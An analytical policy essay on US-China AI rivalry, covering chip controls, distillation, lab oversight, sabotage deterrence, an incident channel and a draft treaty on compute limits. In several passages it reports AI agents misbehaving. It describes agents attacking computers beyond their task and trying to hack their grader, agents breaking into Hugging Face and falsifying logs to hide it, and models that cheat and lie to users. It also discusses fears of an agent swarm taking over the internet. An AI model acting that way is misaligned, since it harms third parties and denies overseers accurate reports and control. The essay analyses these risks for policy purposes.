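Export controls on chips are the oldest of Washington's instruments. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Foreign factories that use American tools or software to make controlled chips need permission too. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of such chips, so a shortage limits how many large models a country can train and how many copies it can run.

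US policy on selling AI chips to China has been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip previously barred from China, to approved Chinese buyers in return for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 his administration tightened the controls again. The changes reflect a disagreement among people who all want America to lead. Some would sell chips to China so that its developers keep depending on American technology. Others oppose such sales, which Amodei compares to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that AI is improving so fast that the United States and its allies have only a limited period in which to set the terms of the competition.

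The two groups also mean different things by leverage. A control gives Washington bargaining power only if Washington might lift it in exchange for something else. If China's leaders believe the restrictions will stay whatever they do, they have no reason to make concessions.

Chips matter less if a rival can copy the finished product, which is why the United States and China are arguing about distillation. A developer distills a strong model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The same week, Anthropic reported that people linked to Alibaba had used 151 million interactions with Claude to copy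 its abilities for Alibaba's model, Qwen, according to the Hungarian site Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026).

Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, and developers everywhere do use it. It is not in itself illegal, although Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use it to build competing models. For that reason, Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, considers it a commercial concern and not a threat to national security. Sources also disagree about how much it has helped Chinese companies. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official calls it the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers describe it as one factor among several.

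Shultz's distinction is hard to maintain if the lead itself is a security asset, because then anything that shortens the lead is a security matter. But American officials seldom mention that distillation has a limit. A company that learns from its rival's answers can follow closely at low cost, but it needs its own research to get ahead.

### Pax Silica

The United States could not enforce chip controls alone. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips, South Korea dominates the memory used with them, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals. If any of these suppliers sold freely to China, American companies would lose business and China would still get its chips.

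Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, brings partner countries together to secure this supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026 on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and strengthening trusted supply chains. Trump made his statement in Shenzhen four days later. The administration therefore accepts common rules on AI in the loose sense of political promises among several states, but these rules concern who may have the technology and impose no limit on what members build with it.

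Amodei proposed a more demanding coalition in June. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety testing, defend one another against hostile AI and reject AI-powered repression. He would begin with democracies and admit other states as they met the standards, hoping that the whole world would eventually join. Pax Silica has no such political test, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined it in January 2026. Chinese officials would see either version as the kind of exclusive group that their 2023 initiative opposes, with some justification. Supporters can reply that no government has a duty to sell a rival the means to overpower it.

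### Control over American companies

In 2026 Washington took considerable power over American AI developers, even though its policy might seem to favor speed over control. In Executive Order 14409, Trump called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Officials could use that time to look for dangerous capabilities and, presumably, useful ones. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

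In June, the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Under US export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. A company that sells to the public can hardly check every user's citizenship, which probably explains why Anthropic withdrew the models altogether until 1 July.

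Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the voluntary framework has become a licensing system in practice. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information on the framework.

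The withdrawal is good evidence that a government committed to winning will restrain its own companies, at real commercial cost, when it thinks security requires it. It is weaker evidence of concern about safety, because the order was aimed at foreigners, and a model that might escape its developers' control would be dangerous whoever used it. The order also treated citizens of allied countries the same as Chinese users, which gives Pax Silica's members less reason to rely on American models in their hospitals and banks. Washington also wanted to keep using the company's technology while denying it to others. At about that time, the Council on Foreign Relations notes, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

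Amodei had proposed clearer rules that same month. Under his plan, qualified third parties would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyber attack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, and the plan included protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The United States could adopt all of this without a treaty. It would then find an international testing requirement much easier to accept later, because its companies' models would already be tested this way.

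### Amodei's conditions for slowing down

Amodei's position shifted over the year, though less than the headlines suggested. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could make them stop. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He changed his mind because AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and because over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

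In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the essays, he nevertheless allows several kinds of restraint, each with its own condition.

| Restraint | Condition | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies build AI somewhat more carefully | Autocracies cannot buy the chips and tools they need, which leaves a buffer of a few years | January 2026 |
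| The government blocks a model | Third-party tests point to an unacceptable risk in one of four areas | June 2026 |
| Governments impose much harsher controls | AI comes to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon | June 2026 |
| American companies slow their progress | They slow by no more than their lead over Chinese projects | September 2026 |
| The United States makes an agreement with China | Both sides can verify it well, or a breach would give no existential military advantage | September 2026 |
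| Anthropic stops | It comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely | November 2026 |

Anthropic made one unconditional promise in the September plan, to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its own risk staff. The next step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, needs government support because some agreements among competitors to slow down would be legally difficult. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes a range of agreements with China, from bans on particular dangerous uses to a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei thinks a broad limit on the pace of development would be much harder, because the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

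The condition in the last row fits poorly with the January essay, where Amodei argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. If he came to think safe AI was impossible, Anthropic's withdrawal would remove one careful developer and leave the danger in place. His reasoning would then imply that everyone should stop, and he has not explained how the world would bring that about.

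Amodei also has a commercial interest in a crackdown on distillation, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and competes with Chinese developers. Shultz also questions Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models, and Shultz sees no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. The *Qiushi* essay published two months later supports Shultz on that point. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the September essay a Cold War playbook disguised as technical concern, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). Trump rejected the slowdown the same weekend, saying that he wanted to keep the lead.

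### How much time a lead buys

A country that slows down to make AI safer uses up its lead. If it is eight months ahead and wants to stay at least three months ahead, it can lose five months of its lead before it must return to its rival's pace. Amodei hoped in September for "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. American companies are only months ahead of Chinese ones, so on present figures his own condition would not allow a delay that long.

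He would reply that the lead can grow. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his plan to widen it over three to five years through chip controls, action against smuggling, closing off remote access to foreign data centres, and better protection against theft and distillation. But he also expected a dangerous swarm within a year, so most of the extra time would come after he most wants it.

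One company cannot use a national lead to slow down on its own, because an American developer that pauses for five months first loses ground to its American competitors. Amodei's plan therefore depends on coordination among American companies before any diplomacy with China. Trump has shown little desire to compel such coordination, although Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes. Without coordination, a lead provides extra time only in theory, because each company uses that time to get further ahead of the others.

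A larger lead, which Amodei calls a buffer, might also alarm the country that is behind. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AI that matches human abilities, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Defenders of the lead can answer that weakness also invites aggression, and that China would pursue the technology anyway. Both answers are plausible, but they don't remove the danger when one side is about to win.

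The New Indian Express describes a model of this race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with a leader and a laggard. The result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Amodei fears the outcome called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. In the model, this outcome disappears when the laggard comes to expect a worse catastrophe, but cutting the laggard's chip supply does not have the same effect. The model is too simple to settle the matter, and chips plainly affect how fast a real laggard can move. But it suggests that convincing Chinese leaders of the danger is worth at least as much effort as denying them hardware, while the September essay gives far more space to hardware.

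### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

The most common complaint about chip controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Chinese developers that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, and the income pays for Huawei's next chip. Scarcity also gives developers a reason to use less computation. Kumari reports that Chinese companies have found ways to cut the computation their models need, and that on one platform Chinese models could handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracked at roughly a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models still did better on the most complex tasks.

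Supporters of the controls reply that China chose self-reliance long before they were imposed. It set up a large state fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the first broad restrictions, and in 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying American chips that Washington was willing to sell. In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei argues that China will develop its own industry "one way or another" and that selling it chips would only give it a boost in the meantime. In another, he concedes that controls can hold China back by a few years at most, because after that it will build its own chips.

 

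That concession makes the controls temporary, even in a supporter's view. They are most valuable if superintelligence, or something close to it, arrives within those few years. If it takes fifteen years, China will have its own chip industry and less reason to listen to Washington, and the United States will have given up the sales and whatever influence came with them. Much of the dispute over self-reliance therefore depends on when people expect powerful AI to arrive, though Amodei would keep the controls even on a longer timeline.

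### Deterrence by sabotage

Export controls slow rivals but cannot stop a determined one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a further safeguard. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this arrangement, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

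The case for deterrence begins with why rivals would fear a state that reaches superintelligence first. That state might keep control of it and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. Rivals have reason to prevent both outcomes, so they will not simply wait to see which happens.

They must first detect the attempt. Large data centres are hard to hide because they draw enormous amounts of power and satellites can see the buildings. Spies and hackers can learn what happens inside. The most alarming sign would be a project in which AI systems carry out AI research with little human involvement, each generation building a better one, because that could produce a sudden and lasting advantage.

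A rival might first secretly sabotage a training run, with the help of an insider or malicious code. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre or its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the site. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which punishes an attack after it happens, sabotage is meant to stop the target state from getting what it wants.

A state holds back if it expects its project to fail. Let G be what it would gain from success, C what it would lose if saboteurs wrecked the project, and p the chance that they succeed. Compared with not trying, the bid is worthwhile only if

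(1 − p)G > pC

If G is 100 and C is 10, saboteurs must succeed more than 91 per cent of the time to make the bid a bad one. If G rises to 1,000, they must succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. This is a problem for the theory, because the high value of superintelligence gives rivals their motive for sabotage but also makes a state willing to accept a very small chance of success. The danger of losing control lowers G and so helps deterrence, but only if the racing government believes the danger is real.

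The scheme would restrain the United States as well as China. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American crash programme for superintelligence, partly because it would invite sabotage. Their advice fits poorly with Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. The scheme also conflicts with efforts to protect the lead. Amodei wants AI companies to strengthen their security so that China cannot steal their models, but security that keeps out thieves will also keep out many saboteurs and leave rival governments less sure of what a laboratory is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want companies to guard their models against terrorists.

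The theory is vaguest about the threshold for a strike. A missile launch is a distinct event, but AI research is automated gradually, and every leading laboratory already uses AI to build AI. A government may strike early and start a conflict over an ordinary commercial project, or wait for certainty and strike too late. The New Indian Express points out that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one where it is answering questions about recipes. Sabotage may also only delay a developer that has kept copies of its work elsewhere. And the threat of sabotage would make it even harder to tell malfunctions from attacks.

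Defenders can reply that red lines have also been vague in nuclear deterrence, and that uncertainty may make governments cautious. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the risks by having states spell out how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary uses of AI. They also suggest inspections, with AI doing some of the checking to protect secrets. States that agreed on which projects count as dangerous and let each other check compliance would already have accepted a common rule, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

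## The case for limited agreements between the United States and China

Rivals can compete and still agree on the few dangers that neither can manage alone. In 1971, while the United States and the Soviet Union were both building missiles, each promised to tell the other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and start a war. Some officials and scholars want the United States and China to make similar agreements about AI, which would not require either government to share its chips, slow its laboratories or accept the other's idea of world order. These agreements would protect people much less than a treaty with inspectors could, but both governments might accept them.

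### An American version and a Chinese one

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American case for limited agreements in New York on 10 November 2026. He said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, but that a dialogue on "superintelligence" (he meant AI in general) would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Ten days later he said that American laboratories must keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two positions are compatible because none of the cooperation he described requires the United States to give up an advantage.

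MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July, want the talks to be a regular exchange between technical experts and not a negotiation. The experts would compare how they test for a short list of dangers: cyber attacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's. The talks would not cover export controls, Chinese access to American models, or China's policy of releasing its models openly.

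Other American supporters of talks are more ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that puts some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the governments to define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas go beyond what the next phase of talks can achieve, and would put off red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

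Chinese proposals for a limited agreement start with shared definitions. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank tied to the security ministry, has called for shared terms for AI risks and a minimum framework. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a similar agenda for the November talks after speaking to someone involved in the negotiations. The two governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

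That last item makes the Chinese agenda stricter than the Brookings one, which imposes no obligations. The Chinese agenda is also broader, because it would give other countries a say. MacCarthy and Schonander would deal separately with wider institutions, including China's proposed organisation.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva the following May, and the meeting went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy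 officials.

The mismatch may have reflected a deeper disagreement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". He also thought they found loss of control abstract and not very relevant to how China was using AI. If he was right on both points, China had little reason to send its engineers.

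Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China was so uninterested in the most powerful AI. He says its developers trail because they lack computing power, not by choice. The Los Angeles Times adds that Beijing has claimed to be behind the United States in past negotiations and won concessions as a result. If Chinese officials resisted in Geneva because they did not believe in the danger, better evidence might change their minds. If they feared that a rule would fix China in second place, evidence alone would not help, and the rule would have to leave open which country leads.

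In Lima that November, the two presidents agreed on their statement about human control of nuclear weapons, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal". The Los Angeles Times describes it as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the published wording is narrower. It covers the decision to use the weapons and does not mention the early-warning systems or analysis on which a president would rely. If a leader had ten minutes to decide and trusted a false alarm from an AI system, the decision would still be a human one.

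### Three summits in 2026

According to Sullivan, Trump's administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model also changed opinion in Beijing. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says that Chinese officials first suspected American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They later worried that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them and leave its telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Anthropic's chief executive had already refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. China therefore had a reason of its own to discuss frontier risks, and Sullivan thought it had lacked one in Geneva.

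Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. Their governments published less than officials described.

| Summit | In a published official account | Only said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Bessent: a "protocol" on best practices will keep models away from non-state groups |
| Washington, September | A US-China dialogue on AI, with another round by November, and a channel for AI incidents | Trump: AI should stay "exactly where it is" |
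| Shenzhen, November | More cooperation on AI (Chinese account) | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI |

After the Beijing summit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue but apparently did not mention Bessent's protocol (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington and Beijing also both announced a relationship of "strategic stability", the summit's main diplomatic phrase. Zongyuan Zoe Liu compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) and concluded that they meant different things by it.

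The first round of the AI dialogue took place in September, shortly before the Washington summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it formed part of the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead those consultations, chaired it. This gave the talks senior attention but put AI safety in the same forum as tariffs. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised keeping the safety talks separate from disputes over chips.

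The summit then produced the firmest commitment so far. China's foreign ministry announced "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", and the White House published nearly the same wording. However, the White House wrote "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, while the Chinese text kept "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This difference lends some support to Liu Chong's concern about shared terms. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the governments did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

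The most striking claim came from the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, and it is also the most weakly documented. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. In the same answer, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second rule is narrower. Warships in both navies carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and these guns would break the first rule but probably not the second.

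No written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The closest Chinese text is Xinhua's account of Xi telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That sentence does not mention armed forces, and Xi had said much the same in Washington. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Neither government has defined the "minimal" guardrails that were also discussed. Both governments did publish the 2024 nuclear statement, although it was narrow and informal.

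It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date as 27 November, but no report of a meeting or its results seems to have followed by early December. The round may have been postponed, or officials may have met without announcing it. The two countries have agreed to build the incident channel, but there is no public sign that anyone can use it yet.

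### Talks between experts

Unofficial meetings, which diplomats call "track two", have gone on longer. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, five years before the nuclear statement, and its members have compiled a shared glossary. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI development. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

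Because nobody in these groups can commit a government, they can discuss topics that officials avoid, but their agreements are not binding. It is hard to tell how much they influence policy, but they produce definitions and draft wording that officials can use when the politics change. Yuyuan Tantian consulted track-two participants for its November agenda and found the prospects for cooperation better than a few months earlier.

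### An incident channel, step by step

The channel would have to handle incidents like the one in July 2026, when, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

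Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could deal with that break-in without contacting the Chinese government. But Chinese developers publish many of their models on the platform, and the Australian case shows that a foreign government's computers are within reach. If the same agents had entered a Chinese hospital's network, the two governments would probably have needed to talk.

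OpenAI would have to tell the US government before the government could tell anyone else. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A company has reasons to delay, such as lawsuits and embarrassment, and an early warning mostly benefits others. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. In the hospital case, 15 days would be far too long, because Chinese investigators might find the intruders on the first day and start looking for someone to blame.

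Officials would then need a threshold for alerting the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggests a lower threshold that would cover any unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Hugging Face break-in meets Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's, since the reports describe an intrusion and a cover-up but no serious physical or economic harm.

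Triolo's threshold seems better for preventing a misunderstanding. Before any harm occurs, a government that finds foreign AI agents in its systems has to decide what they are doing. But if every stray login required an alert, the people receiving them would soon stop paying attention. A workable rule might require an alert when an agent has entered systems in the other country without permission and its developer cannot show that it has stopped.

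The alert must also reach someone who understands it. Neither Bessent nor He could do much with a list of compromised servers. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. An alert may also go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

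The hardest part is deciding what the alert should contain. In the hospital case, Chinese engineers would need the time of the intrusion, the addresses it came from, the machines it reached and a way to recognise the agents. They would not need the model's weights or a description of how OpenAI trained it. But to fix the software flaw the agents used, they might have to know what it was, and the US government might prefer to keep it secret for its own spies. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

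China would also want evidence that the intrusion was an accident. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The logs falsified by the agents make this harder, because OpenAI's first account of the July break-in could have been sincere but wrong. An early alert should therefore state what the company does not yet know, and later messages should correct it. If the first message sounded certain and then proved false, Chinese officials might take an honest mistake for a lie.

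Finally, the two sides need an agreed response. The United States could order the company to shut down the agents, keep the original records and send updates every few hours. China could isolate the hospital's network and hold off retaliation while the updates continued. The September texts don't commit either country to any of these steps.

Would a government really send such an alert? Let q be the chance that the other side discovers the intrusion by itself, R the damage if it then mistakes the accident for an attack, and E the cost of admitting the accident. If an alert removes the misunderstanding completely, sending it is worthwhile when

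qR > E

If R is 100 and E is 5, a government should send the alert whenever the chance of discovery exceeds 5 per cent. For a minor incident with an R of 10, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent. So governments have a strong interest in reporting dangerous incidents that the other side is likely to notice, and a much weaker interest in reporting those it is likely to miss. An alert achieves much less if the other side doesn't believe it, so its contents matter a great deal.

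A channel for reporting accidents requires less trust than a limit on training would, because an American official who reports an accident does so to protect the United States, whether or not China would report its own.

### Doubts about the talks

Two and a half years of diplomacy have produced one published sentence on nuclear weapons, one or two rounds of an official dialogue, and a channel that exists mainly on paper. A sceptic can fairly say that the governments have agreed only to what they already wanted. An earlier promise also gives some reason for caution. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

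Supporters of the talks answer that talking can still be useful. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Knowing what the other side fears makes its behaviour easier to interpret. This is a reasonable argument for a first meeting, but a weaker one for a fifth. The incident channel is a better test, because officials can show that it works without revealing secrets. They could name the offices at each end, publish the threshold and hold a drill.

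Critics also worry about leaks. From an alert about the Hugging Face break-in, Beijing would have learned that OpenAI's agents could penetrate a major platform, which is useful intelligence about American capabilities. Exchanges on testing are riskier still, since a good test for whether a model can help build a weapon may reveal what the builder would need to know. The governments can reduce the danger by sharing general methods and keeping the most sensitive questions to themselves. News of serious incidents also tends to come out anyway, as it did in July. A dishonest government might launch an attack and then report it as an accident, but the victim would not have to believe the report and would lose little by receiving it.

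The bargaining problem is more serious, because it has already happened in other fields. China suspended several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to the island. A safety channel that either side can suspend in protest is most likely to fail in a crisis, when the two countries need it most. The dialogue is easier to suspend in this way because it is part of the trade talks, where the same officials bargain over tariffs and other trade disputes.

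American support for AI talks with China may depend on the United States being ahead. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said in May 2026 that he did not think the talks would happen if China were ahead. He described the aim as putting American best practices and values in place and rolling them out to the world. Chan likewise thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve the talks. Support that depends on a lead could disappear as the gap closes, just when each side would have most reason to fear the other's next model. Tying the talks to a lead also confirms the suspicion Sullivan described, that American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind.

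So far the talks have survived. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including through rented computing power abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. Three days later the leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. That is encouraging, but such promises are easy to make at a friendly summit. A better safeguard would be a written commitment to keep the incident channel open whatever happens to trade, with technical staff, not ministers, running it day to day.

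The talks also leave AI development almost untouched. Both countries could report every accident promptly and still race to build systems that nobody can control. An alert comes after something has gone wrong, which might be too late if a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, as Anthropic's chief executive fears. Supporters can reply that a record of accidents would show both governments how close they had come to disaster, and might persuade them to do more. Yuyuan Tantian argues that nobody can learn how the risks are changing without a record of cases, which depends on reports.

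A modest extension of the talks could also cover development. In a Caixin commentary on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could write such duties into its own law and compare results with the other, without a treaty or a ceiling on capability. The duties would have to cover how companies run their own tests, because the Hugging Face break-in began during such a test.

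## The case for binding limits on AI development

An incident channel can alert governments to a dangerous AI system only after someone has built it. Supporters of binding limits want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to control it. Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for this in late 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out what such a ban might require. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI.

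### A danger to the winner as well

The Trump administration assumes that whichever country builds the most powerful AI will control it, but Scher and colleagues doubt that any country could. Developers shape a model's goals through automated training, which adjusts up to trillions of numbers, instead of writing the goals into it. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to say why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Today's models still cheat on tasks and lie to users, although their developers try to prevent both. A company can correct such faults in its next version, but it might not get a second chance with a system capable of overpowering people.

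If this is right, an American superintelligence would endanger Americans as much as a Chinese one would, and building it first would not protect anyone. A binding limit would then serve national security in the ordinary sense. Each state would give up a system it could not have controlled anyway, and in return would be safer from the same kind of system built abroad.

The case for binding limits holds even if disaster is uncertain. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Governments already require strict precautions against far less likely accidents, for example in the nuclear industry. The survey answers are informed guesses that nobody can test, but a government that took a figure anywhere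 near 10 per cent seriously would have to treat AI as one of its main security problems.

Even a high risk justifies a limit only if the limit would work. The world could be worse off if careful developers stopped and a careless one carried on in secret. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They also think that partial restraint achieves little. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. They therefore want a limit that covers every country.

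### How the draft agreement works

Under the draft, each member promises not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone within its borders from doing so. The United States and China would lead the coalition, since no agreement could work without both. Other states would join for security and access to AI infrastructure, and the coalition could sanction those that refused. Taiwan, which is important in chipmaking, could take part without signing by declaring itself bound by the rules and admitting inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

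The main restriction is on the amount of computation that goes into training a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles |
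| Above 10²³, when further training a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses, but they deliberately set the ban's threshold low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, since many are freely downloadable and can't be recalled. The draft would stop developers from building larger models or greatly improving the old ones.

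To keep anyone from breaking the ban in secret, members would register their chips. The rule would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, members would have to locate all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and list the type, number and location of the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies could still own their chips, although the owners of small clusters might have to house them in a larger data centre and use them remotely.

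The figure of 16 is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to reach each threshold. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could therefore reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

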